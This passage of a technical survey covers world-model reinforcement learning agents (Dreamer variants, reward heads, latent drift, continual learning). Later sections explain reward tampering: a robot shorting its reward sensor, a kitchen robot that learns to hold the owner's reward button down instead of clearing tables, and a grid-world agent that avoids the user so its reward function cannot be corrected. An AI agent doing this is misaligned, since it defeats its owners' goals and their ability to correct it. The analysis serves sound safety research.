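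This is encouraging, but it comes from one task, on which the agent averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points. A model can predict returns fairly accurately when they are usually low. Spieler and Behnke also studied Dog Run, in which a simulated dog has 38 controls. TD-MPC2, an existing planning agent, overestimated future reward early in training on this task and underestimated it later. In a related agent, episodes in which five critics disagreed more tended to have much lower returns. Dream-MPC therefore subtracts a penalty for such disagreement from a plan's score. The penalty doesn't help every planner, since adding it to TD-MPC2's lowered average performance in all three groups of tasks.

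In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) rely more on the objective itself. They train a small network to steer a frozen robot policy, and for a set of simulated tabletop tasks they train it entirely in imagined rollouts. The reward comes from a success classifier, which predicts from the latent state whether the task is complete. They train the classifier on recorded demonstrations, using the states after completion as positive examples. Each imagined step classified as a success earns a reward of 1, and the rollout ends once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90.

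Ending the rollout stops the steering network from collecting more reward by staying in a state that the classifier accepts. But a false success can still bring some reward, so Tharwat and colleagues also penalize actions that differ from the frozen policy's, much as Dreamer 4 penalizes leaving its prior policy. Making this penalty ten times weaker on a task of switching off a lightbulb worsened performance in the actual environment, and they name model exploitation as one possible cause. With the stronger penalty, average success in the actual environment rose from 63.7 to 79.8 percent across eight tasks, each trained separately. On a real robot arm, the same approach improved performance on three tasks by 20 to 40 percentage points.

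For another set of tasks, Tharwat and colleagues had only A2World, a pretrained world model that had never seen those tasks. They replayed the actions from recorded demonstrations inside A2World. A policy trained to imitate these imagined replays succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for a policy trained to imitate the original demonstrations. On tasks that A2World had trained on, the two kinds of policy did about equally well. Tharwat and colleagues therefore took rewards from the environment instead of training a reward model in A2World's latent space. The test shows that A2World is inaccurate on the new tasks. They predict that a steering network would exploit those inaccuracies, but the test doesn't show this because nothing in it searches for errors.

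### Strong agents with weak models

Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds, in which the controller collects new experience in the real environment, the model trains on it, and the controller then trains again. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined five agents that learn this way. They trained each agent, froze its final world model, and used the agent's own learning method to train a new policy from scratch inside that model.

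Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. Four of the original agents scored between 17.7 and 20.8, and the policies trained in their frozen models scored between −21.0 and −9.6 in the real game. The fifth agent, DreamerV3, scored −5.5, and the policy trained in its frozen model scored −20.9. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games. For each agent, the new policies did worse than the original in at least 22 games.

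When an unrelated controller played in the frozen models, balls vanished or reversed direction without hitting anything, although the agents' own policies had produced consistent-looking games in the same models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be accurate only near the current policy's behavior, because new experience keeps correcting it as the policy changes. To test this, they froze the models at various points and let the rest of the training continue. DreamerV3 dropped from 1.0 to −19.0 or lower and DIAMOND from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2, but Simulus didn't drop. Continual correction is therefore part of the explanation, at least for some agents.

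It is less clear whether the new policies exploited the models, because Lu and colleagues don't report how these policies scored inside the models. The policies may have found tricks like the one with the fireballs, or they may have learned too little from the models, as in *Take Cover* at a temperature of 0.10. The comparison also uses one training run per agent.

One fault arises because the ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so a model can lose it and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues added a training term for errors in the region around the ball, and policies trained in the resulting models improved for four of the five designs. Even so, the best average across two sets of recorded games was only 2.8. Ha and Schmidhuber had seen the same problem in 2018. Their vision model reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in *Take Cover* but lost road tiles that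 mattered in the racing game. They suggested training it together with a model that predicts rewards, so that the latent state would keep what the task depends on, but noted that such an encoder might need retraining for each new task.

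## Dreamer: a reward predictor trained together with the latent state

Dreamer is a series of agents that train their encoder together with a reward predictor, as Ha and Schmidhuber suggested. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 outperformed specialized algorithms across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them.

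Dreamer's agent receives rewards from its environment, and a reward head is trained to predict them from the latent state while the latent representation is still being learned. Unlike the designer in Hibbard's proposal, Dreamer's designer does not write a utility function over the latent state.

### Three losses and a reward head

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model. It has the usual memory $h_t$, encoder $q$, latent dynamics $p$ and decoder, and it adds two predictors that take the latent state as input:

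$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{continuation:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The flag $c_t$ is 1 while an episode goes on and 0 when it ends. Training draws recorded sequences of 64 steps and minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, at every step:

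$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the enclosed term as fixed. The prediction loss is low when the model can accurately predict the image, reward and continuation flag from the latent state. The dynamics loss moves the prediction made before the image arrives toward the encoder's output. The representation loss moves the encoder's output toward that prediction, which favours features the model can predict.

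An encoder could reduce both divergences by ignoring the image, because a latent state with no information about the image is easy to predict. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) guards against this. Once the divergence between the two distributions falls to that floor, the last two losses have no further effect and only the prediction loss still trains the model.

The reward head is a small network that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible rewards, spaced more widely as they get larger, and predicts their mean. If the kitchen robot's latent state leaves a 30 percent chance that the last cup is on the floor, a well-trained head predicts 0.7, the same value as Hibbard's average over hidden states. In Hibbard's version the designer supplied the utilities of 1 and 0, whereas this head learned them from the owner's button presses. The head's output weights start at zero, so before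 training it predicts zero reward everywhere. Hafner and colleagues had found that random starting weights led to large imaginary rewards, which delayed learning.

The encoder changes throughout training, so latent states saved with old experience go out of date. DreamerV3 replaces them with newly computed ones whenever it trains on that experience. The reward head trains on the same batches, so it can adjust to the new encoding, at least for situations that still appear in the data. Training on a sequence of tasks tests what happens for situations that no longer appear.

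### One return, computed twice

The actor learns from imagined rollouts of 15 steps. To score them, DreamerV3 combines predicted rewards $\hat r$ with the critic's estimates $v$ in a quantity called the λ-return. With the time indices used by Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, a later variant of the agent, it is

$$R_t = \hat r_{t+1} + \gamma\, \hat c_{t+1}\big((1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T,$$

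with $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. At each step the formula puts 5 percent of the weight on the critic's estimate and 95 percent on what happens later in the rollout. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would follow.

Take a rollout of three steps in which the robot pushes the last cup behind the cereal box. Nobody would press the button for this, so all three rewards should be 0. Let the critic's estimates be $v_0 = 0.8$, $v_1 = 0.7$, $v_2 = 0.6$ and $v_3 = 0.6$, falling because the cup gets harder to reach. Working backwards:

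$$
\begin{aligned}
R_3 &= 0.6\\
R_2 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.6) = 0.5982\\
R_1 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.5982) = 0.5965\\
R_0 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.5965) = 0.5999
\end{aligned}
$$

Now suppose the reward head mistakes the hidden cup for a cleared table and predicts $\hat r_2 = 1$. Then $R_1$ rises to 1.5965, and

$$R_0 = 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 1.5965) = 1.5470.$$

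Training makes the actor more likely to take an action if the return exceeds the critic's estimate, and less likely if the return is lower. (DreamerV3 also divides the difference by the typical range of returns when that range is above 1, and adds a small bonus for varied actions.) With correct rewards, the difference is $0.60 - 0.80 = -0.20$, so the robot learns to avoid pushing the cup out of sight. One false reward raises the difference to $+0.75$, so the robot learns to push the cup out of sight.

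The error also spreads to earlier steps. Each step back multiplies its effect by $\gamma\lambda \approx 0.947$, so a false reward would still add 58% of its value to the return for an action ten steps earlier. The critic trains on the same returns and learns to overestimate the value of the starting state. This inflates the returns of other rollouts that end near that state, even if they never reach the state where the reward head was wrong.

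DreamerV3 can correct such a mistake because it keeps acting in the real environment while all its networks learn, whereas nothing could have corrected it during the controller's training in *Take Cover*. When the robot pushes a real cup behind a real box and receives no reward, that experience becomes training data for the reward head. The critic also trains on recorded sequences with the rewards received, at 0.3 times the weight of its training on imagined sequences. However, the robot has to act on a mistake before the reward can correct it.

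### How much the images contribute

Images and rewards both shape DreamerV3's latent state, and Hafner and colleagues tested the contribution of each on 14 tasks. In one version, they stopped the gradients from reward and value prediction before these could change the latent state, and in the other, they stopped the gradients from reconstructing observations. The reward head could still learn in both versions, but from a latent state shaped by only one of the two sources.

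Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Reward and value gradients brought a further improvement on only some of the tasks.

The reward still anchors the objective in the version without reward gradients, because received rewards determine which latent states the agent seeks. The images mainly determine which differences between situations the latent state can represent. The ablation suggests that a latent state trained to reconstruct images usually contains what a reward head needs, so training the two together adds less than Ha and Schmidhuber's suggestion might lead one to expect. Tasks like Pong, where the reward depends on a few pixels, may be exceptions, but the overall result doesn't establish this.

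The result is also specific to one design. Burchi and Timofte stopped the reconstruction gradients and trained the world model to predict value, reward, episode continuation and the agent's own past actions instead. They found that batch normalization, a rescaling step, was crucial for keeping the latent states from collapsing into uninformative constants. Their agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on a standard set of Atari games. It outperformed DreamerV3 on control tasks whose backgrounds were replaced with unrelated videos, because DreamerV3 used its latent state to encode the videos. Reconstruction is therefore one way to keep a latent state informative, but it also preserves irrelevant information.

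Sometimes designers also adjust the observations to suit the reward. In DreamerV3's *Minecraft* task, the agent earns 1 point the first time in an episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. Two moments that look identical can earn different rewards, depending on what the agent obtained up to half an hour earlier. Hafner and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra input that lists the largest number of each item it has held so far. This input shows which items the agent has already obtained, so the agent doesn't have to remember them for up to 36,000 steps. An owner who wants an agent to keep a kitchen clean usually can't supply a similar list of what determines the reward.

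DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training it found one in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

### Dreamer 4: freezing the model before the agent trains in it

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learns *Minecraft* entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It therefore lacks the continual correction that DreamerV3 gets from acting. Its training has three phases.

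The first stage builds the world model. A tokenizer, which combines an encoder and a decoder, learns to compress video frames by reconstructing images that have parts masked out. Its weights then stay frozen, and a transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions.

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add tokens that specify the current task, such as mining a log, and train a policy head and a reward head on them. The policy head imitates the human players, and the reward head predicts whether the task has just succeeded, as determined by events logged in the recordings. Both heads predict several steps ahead. The researchers also keep training the transformer to predict the video, so that it doesn't lose what it has learned.

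The third phase trains only the policy head and a new value head, using reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The transformer and the reward head stay fixed, so this phase cannot change the latent representation that the reward head was trained on. Training the whole transformer in this phase brings small further gains, but the earlier losses must then continue too, or the reward head and the other parts could stop working properly.

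Two design choices keep the task from influencing the model's predictions. First, the task tokens can attend to all the others, but no other token can attend to them, so the predicted future depends on the agent's actions and not on its task. Otherwise the model might learn from successful players that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to mine one. Second, Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics without the half of the data that was selected because a player completed a task, since including it would make the predictions too optimistic.

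The policy's training includes a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the imitation policy:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s)\big], \qquad \beta = 0.3.$$

If the new policy always takes an action that human players chose one time in ten, the penalty is $0.3 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.7$. If they chose it one time in a million, the penalty is about 4.1. This keeps the policy near behaviour on which the model and the reward head have training data, and it discourages unusual tricks. It does little to stop the policy from pursuing a false reward for something that players did all the time.

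Dreamer 4 also uses only the sign of the difference between return and estimated value when it updates the policy. In the kitchen example, one false reward changes this difference from $-0.20$ to $+0.75$, and only the change of sign would affect the update. A reward predicted a hundred times too high would have no larger direct effect on the policy, although the value head would still learn the inflated number.

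Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. They gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 subtasks to work through. The table compares Dreamer 4 with its policy before imagination training and with an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model.

| Item obtained (% of episodes) | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4, after imagination training |
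|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Success in the real game rose after imagination training, most of all on the difficult items. It should have fallen if the training had mainly taught the policy to exploit the model or the reward head. The iron pickaxe is stronger evidence than the diamond, which Dreamer 4 found in only seven episodes. The comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed and how much a more accurate model did. Dreamer 4's 0.7 percent also can't be compared with DreamerV3's 0.4 percent, because DreamerV3 had half as much time per episode, practised in the game itself and could craft items with a single abstract action.

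The model still has faults that a less constrained policy might exploit. It retains only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the predicted inventory sometimes change into others. Several of the 20 tasks consist of obtaining a particular item, so a reward head could reward the policy for a pickaxe that appeared through a prediction error.

### Scoring states that no camera has seen

DreamerV3 trains its reward head on $z_t$, which the encoder computes using the image. In imagined rollouts, the head instead takes $\hat z_t$ as input, which the dynamics model predicts without an image. The dynamics and representation losses reduce the KL divergence between the distributions of $z_t$ and $\hat z_t$, but only until it reaches 1 nat.

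A decisive fact can fit below this floor. Suppose the dishwasher's light shows whether the last cup is inside, and the model gives both possibilities a probability of one half before the image arrives. This fact alone adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the divergence. If the model predicts everything else perfectly, the total is below the floor, and neither loss improves the prediction. The reward head can meanwhile learn to rely on the light, because that information is always available during training, whereas in imagination the light comes on at random.

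The most direct remedy is to train the reward head on imagined states as well. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Perception into Imagination* with an agent based on DreamerV3. The agent walks through a maze to a series of targets, many of which it has seen earlier but can no longer see. Starting from recorded states, Li and colleagues rolled the model forward 15 steps along the recorded actions, with no new images, and trained the reward head to predict the rewards the agent had received at those steps. This "open-loop" loss updates only the reward head.

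They combined it with an explicit memory of where the targets are. During a rollout, the model updates the current target's direction and distance as the agent moves. In every version below, the actor and critic read this memory directly. The scores are average returns over 12 training runs, or six for the larger maze.

| Version | Memory Maze 9×9 | Memory Maze 13×13 | MiniWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
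| Reward head trained as usual | 19.1 | 23.4 | 18.1 |
| Open-loop training added | 19.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 |
| Open-loop training, and the reward head reads the memory | 25.2 | 30.4 | 21.8 |

Open-loop training alone made no clear difference in the small maze, lowered the score in the large one and raised it in MiniWorld, a maze with different graphics and movement. One plausible explanation is that open-loop training can't supply information missing from the imagined latent state. If that state doesn't contain a target's position, the head can at best spread the predicted reward over all the times when the agent might arrive. The large maze has more places that the latent state could fail to retain.

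The full method improved on the usual training in all three environments. Li and colleagues didn't test the memory-reading reward head without open-loop training, so the two changes may depend on each other.

They also measured how strongly the head anticipates a reward by comparing its predictions around an arrival with those at other times. In the small maze, with open-loop training but no access to the memory, the score was 0.48 for visible targets and 0.15 for remembered targets out of view. Access to the memory raised these to 0.68 and 0.59. Without that access, an actor could have imagined walking to the right place and received almost no credit for it. A mismatch between seen and imagined states can therefore cause the head to miss real successes as well as predict false ones.

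In another variant, Li and colleagues let the reward head read the memory but kept the memory constant during each rollout, so a target recorded as two metres away stayed at two metres however far the agent walked. The average return in MiniWorld was 3.4, compared with 18.5 for the same agent when its reward head could not read the memory. The stored information was correct when the rollout began, but it became stale as the agent moved and no longer meant what it had in the head's training data.

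### A reward head inside the delusion box

An accurate reward head predicts the reward that the agent will receive, which is a problem if the agent can influence how it receives rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot could discover this by accident, without planning to.

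The kitchen robot's version is simple enough to calculate. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the cups are in the dishwasher and $x_2 = 1$ if something is pressing the owner's button, with both 0 otherwise. Give the robot a linear reward head:

$$\hat r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

In the first history, the robot sometimes leaves the cups out and gets no reward, and sometimes puts them away, and then the owner presses the button. The data are $(0,0) \to 0$ and $(1,1) \to 1$. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at $w_1 = w_2 = \tfrac12$, so the head predicts a reward of one half for pressing the button while the cups are still on the table, which may be enough to make the actor try it.

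The second history is the same except that the robot's elbow once hits the button by accident while the cups are still out. This adds the data point $(0,1) \to 1$, and the only weights that fit all the data are now $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. After this one accident, the reward head gives the dishwasher no weight, which is correct as a prediction of received reward.

With a discount factor of 0.997, the actor earns far more from holding the button down than from clearing tables. If clearing a table takes 100 steps and earns one press, and there is always another table, the total discounted reward is about 2.9. Holding the button down earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-0.997) \approx 333$.

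Joint training does not protect against this. If reconstruction had left the button out of the latent state, the reward loss would help to bring it in, because the button predicts the reward better than anything else. The reward loss helps the latent state keep information that predicts reward, whether that information is about the task or about the channel that reports on it.

Whether Dreamer escapes the delusion box therefore depends on what the box can alter. If the box can only fake images, and the owner still decides when to press the reward button, Dreamer can learn to leave it alone. When the robot plays itself a video of a tidy kitchen and gets no reward, the reward head learns to predict 0 for latent states that record that the robot started the video. If the box can also write the reward, as in Ring and Orseau's version, the head learns to predict 1 after the robot turns the box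 on, and Dreamer approximates their reward-seeking agent. Hibbard's argument doesn't apply to that case, because it needs a utility function that doesn't come from the channel the agent can fake.

### Planning with the current reward function

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, and Everitt and colleagues analyse it under the name current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the reward function in force at time $t$, which the agent may be able to change. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximizes the second:

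$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \theta_k).$$

The modified agent rates every future state by today's function, as Hibbard's agent does when it chooses a successor.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function starts out wrong and favours rocks. The agent can have the function corrected by passing the user, or set it itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make rocks and diamonds both worth 1, and collects both. A modified agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and keeps collecting rocks. If the modified agent instead plans as though its present reward function will guide all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the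 user, has its reward function corrected and collects diamonds.

Dreamer scores each imagined state with its current reward head, but this does not implement the proposal, because the head learned to predict $R(s_t; \theta_t)$, the reward as received, including the effects of any tampering. After the elbow accident, the current head already predicts high reward for pressing the button. The proposal needs a reward function separate from the prediction of future rewards, such as a classifier that people train by labelling recordings of the kitchen. Dreamer could apply that classifier to imagined latent states. An accidental press would then not affect the scores unless somebody labelled it a success.

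Even so, the guarantee is narrow. It assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which fails if, for example, other people can inspect the function and respond to it. It also assumes that the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force. The agent that accepts corrections has no motive to protect its reward function, so accidents can change the function just as the user can. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes. The agent may also still fake the function's input, and preventing that requires a second measure, such as Hibbard's.

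Alternatively, the robot could treat button presses as evidence about what the owner wants. It would then have a reason to make the evidence more informative, but no reason to manufacture it. In the two-history example, the robot would follow a rule that presses by its elbow carry no information, which removes the misleading data point. But it can't learn that rule from its data, because it never observes what the owner wants. The designer has to specify how feedback arises, including how it can go wrong, and is unlikely to anticipate the shower.

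Dreamer 4 avoids part of the problem by freezing its reward head before the policy starts training in imagination, so nothing the policy does there can train the head to predict reward for tampering. If the recorded players never tampered, the head has no examples of it, and its predictions for such states are guesses, as in the first history, where an untried button press was already valued at one half. The penalty for leaving the human prior makes those states hard to reach, but if the policy reaches them anyway, the frozen head's errors can't be corrected.

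## A Dreamer agent on a chain of tasks: what happens when the latent space changes

DreamerV3's reward head adapts to the changing encoder most easily when the agent has only one task. Suppose the kitchen robot spends a month clearing tables and the next month sorting laundry. The encoder keeps changing during the second month, but the robot sees no cleared tables and gets no rewards for them. Zidan and colleagues list this drift in the encoder as an open challenge for latent world models, because it makes imagined data inconsistent.

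### A quarter turn of the latent space

Take a latent state with two coordinates and a fixed reward $\hat r = w \cdot z$ with $w = (1, 0)$. The encoder maps a cleared table to $z = (1, 0)$ and a table with cups on it to $z = (0, -1)$, so the two situations score 1 and 0. Further training then turns the latent space by 90 degrees:

$$
R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
R\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
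R\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The cleared table now scores 0 and the table with cups scores 1. Neither the kitchen nor the reward function has changed, but a robot that maximizes this reward will leave the cups out. Training for prediction doesn't prevent this rotation, because the decoder and the latent dynamics can rotate with the encoder.

Turning $w$ in the same way, to $w' = Rw = (0, 1)$, restores every situation's old score exactly. This is a simple case of what de Blanc's translation between models tries to achieve, but it requires knowing $R$, and the robot has only data.

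Suppose the agent has kept one photograph of a cleared table, labelled with a reward of 1. The new encoder maps the photograph to $(0, 1)$. Gradient descent from $w = (1, 0)$ changes only the second coordinate and ends at $w = (1, 1)$. The cleared table scores 1 again, but so does the table with cups. Adding a second photograph, of the table with cups, labelled with a reward of 0, moves $w$ to $(0, 1)$, and both tables then score correctly. With $d$ coordinates, a linear reward needs $d$ examples with linearly independent latent vectors. A neural reward head usually needs many more, because the encoder may change differently in different parts of the latent space.

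The robot must also keep the photographs themselves. If it had saved only the latent vector $(1, 0)$ and its reward of 1, training on that record would preserve the outdated $w$. It could do without the rewards if it kept copies of the old encoder and reward head, which can score each photograph. A new head can learn to match those scores, but it would also learn the old head's mistakes.

### Four puzzles in a row

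Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on chains of tasks to find out which of their networks forgets old tasks. The world model has 17 million parameters and the actor 1.8 million. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles that the agent sees as images. In the main chain, the agent has to unlock a door with a key (DoorKey), get through gaps in a wall (SimpleCrossing) and in a strip of lava (LavaGap), and find its way through two rooms (MultiRoom).

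The agent acts in only one task at a time. It moves on when it averages at least 0.6 on every task so far in three consecutive tests, or after 150,000 steps. The replay buffer keeps all of the agent's experience, and the world model continues to train on the whole buffer. Most experiments have three runs with different random seeds.

Despite the full buffer, none of the three runs passed all four tasks at the end. All three lost SimpleCrossing, which finished at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, while DoorKey stayed near 0.96, LavaGap near 0.94 and MultiRoom near 0.8.

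The reward head is an obvious possible cause, and Nijjer had predicted in writing that it would forget some tasks. To test this, Nijjer subtracted the head's average predicted reward at moments without reward from its average at moments of real success. The prediction was wrong. For SimpleCrossing, this difference at the end of the chain was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value just after the agent learned the task. The head also did well on episodes from the end of training, when the actor often failed. The difference there was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on selected episodes, and the head predicted no false rewards on failures.

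The latent space had still changed. Nijjer encoded old observations with the final encoder and measured how strongly a frozen copy of the earlier actor preferred its old actions. The margin was +4.5 and +2.7 for two of the more stable tasks but −0.25 for a less stable one, so on that task the frozen actor no longer favoured the actions it had learned. The reward head had kept training on the vectors as they changed and could still read them, like $w$ after the second photograph.

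Another experiment shows a more drastic change. Nijjer froze the actor after it had learned a first task, while the world model went on to learn a second. The frozen actor then scored 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 on the first task. Without replay, an actor that kept training did little better, with its score falling from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12. Nijjer describes the frozen-actor test as also run without replay, a condition in which new experience completely overwrites the old latent states. Its scores therefore don't measure the milder drift that occurs with replay, and they can't be compared directly with the reward-head ratios. A frozen reward head would probably fail in the same way, because it reads the same vectors as the actor, but Nijjer didn't test one.

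In another design, Nijjer stored one frozen actor for each of the four tasks and had a router choose among them. Three of five runs passed, and the stored actors averaged 0.62 on SimpleCrossing. Nijjer blames the shortfall on the quality of the stored actors. So a changing encoder evidently doesn't ruin every frozen network that uses its output.

The choice of tasks also helps the reward head. In all four puzzles, the agent earns its reward by reaching a green goal square, so training on any one of them helps the head predict reward in the others. Clearing a table and setting it for dinner would be a harder pair, because an image of an empty table would earn a high reward in the first task and a low one in the second.

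### An accurate reward head and a lost skill

If the reward head still detects success at SimpleCrossing, the actor should be able to relearn the task in imagination. Nijjer froze the whole world model at the end of each run, started imagined rollouts from recorded SimpleCrossing states, and retrained only the actor. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill in all three runs. One actor reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, another dropped to 0.0 and also got worse at a second skill, and the third never got above 0.57.

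Imitation worked in all three. In this version, the actor generates imagined rollouts, the frozen networks score them, and the actor learns to copy the actions in the top-scoring quarter. It passed 0.75 on the real task after 2,000 to 7,500 updates, without taking any new steps in the environment.

The agent got worse at earning the reward even though its reward head was accurate. The reward head and the latent dynamics were the same in both versions, so neither can fully explain the failure. Nijjer suggests, but has not tested, that the critic's estimates are too high and that reinforcement learning trains the actor to pursue them. Consistent with this, the critic's average estimate for states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91 over the chain, even though the actor was getting worse at one of those tasks.

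### Lava and empty promises

Nijjer then made this imitation part of ordinary training, so that the agent rehearsed every earlier task while learning a new one. All three runs now passed all four tasks at the end, but their performance on LavaGap was unstable. In the tests after they had learned it, they passed it only 27, 19 and 42 percent of the time.

The fault was in how the imagined rollouts were scored. An imagined rollout lasts 15 steps, but a LavaGap episode lasts about 10, and 99.7 percent of the imagined episodes ended before the rollout did. The original score summed the predicted rewards over all 15 steps and added the critic's estimate for the last state, so it included latent states from after the episode had ended, on which the model had never trained. In 10 to 38 percent of the rollouts that the actor copied, the agent walked into the lava.

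Nijjer's first correction gave less weight to outcomes the agent was unlikely to survive long enough to reach. On longer tasks, this caused the opposite error. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the correction shrank the reward for success along with everything after it, while a rollout that wandered without reaching the goal kept the critic's high estimate of its future. The score had a 0.004 probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

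The rule that fixed both errors puts achieved reward first. Let $c_t$ be the predicted probability that the episode continues after step $t$, and $p_t = \prod_{k<t} c_k$ the probability that it lasts until step $t$. Let $\hat r_t$ be the predicted rewards and $v_H$ the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout of $H$ steps. The achieved reward $A$ and the score $S$ are then

$$
A = \sum_{t<H} p_t\,\gamma^t\,\hat r_t, \qquad
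S = A + p_H\,\gamma^H v_H + \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } A > 0.3, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Three invented rollouts, all with a discount factor of 0.997, illustrate what each part does. In the first, the agent reaches the goal at step 5 for a reward of 0.9, and the critic's estimate after the episode ends, which is meaningless, is 0.1. In the second, the agent wanders for 15 steps, and the critic's final estimate is 0.95. In the third, the agent walks into lava at step 5, and the critic's estimate after the end, also meaningless, is 1.2.

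| Imagined rollout | Original score | Ignoring what follows the end | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.98 | 0.89 | 10.89 |
| Wanders | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Walks into lava | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The original score ranks the lava highest. Ignoring anything after the episode ends corrects that error, but wandering still scores slightly higher than success. Success ranks highest only when the bonus of 10 is added. With the full rule, the agent passed LavaGap in 95, 100 and 67 percent of the later tests. All three runs still passed every task, and SimpleCrossing averaged 0.815.

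The achieved reward $A$ is still only what the head predicts in imagination. If the head wrongly predicts 0.5 for some latent state, a rollout through that state gets the bonus too, and the actor learns to reproduce that rollout. The threshold of 0.3 suits puzzles with a single reward of at most 1, but a task with many small rewards would need a different rule.

### How far three runs reach

Nijjer compared rehearsal in imagination with a simpler method that copies successful episodes directly from the buffer. The simpler method also passed all four tasks in every run. It retained less of SimpleCrossing, averaging 0.684, and each of its runs scored below every run with imagined rehearsal. On a chain of eight tasks, imagined rehearsal passed all eight in each of three runs, but Nijjer did not test any other method on a chain that long.

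Nijjer did this work alone on one workstation over about three weeks. Two runs with the same seed can turn out very differently, so averages over three runs are rough. Nijjer tested only one order of tasks for each chain length and left out candidate tasks that the agent couldn't learn by itself. However, Nijjer fixed the protocols and pass marks in advance and reports the predictions that failed. The repository for *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* includes data from 31 runs, so others can check the analysis. The finding that the reward head survives is the most secure, since it held in every run and went against Nijjer's prediction. The claim that actors in general forget while world models remember needs testing in larger environments and on tasks whose rewards conflict.

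*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) provides independent evidence that a network can keep a skill while its internal representation changes. Si and Qin trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence, with replay. Its accuracy on old tasks almost always stayed at 95 percent or higher, but the correlation between its early and late activity on the same test trials fell to 0.59. The replay trained the network's outputs on correct answers, which is closer to Nijjer's imitation than to reinforcement learning.

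### Freezing, replaying and re-encoding

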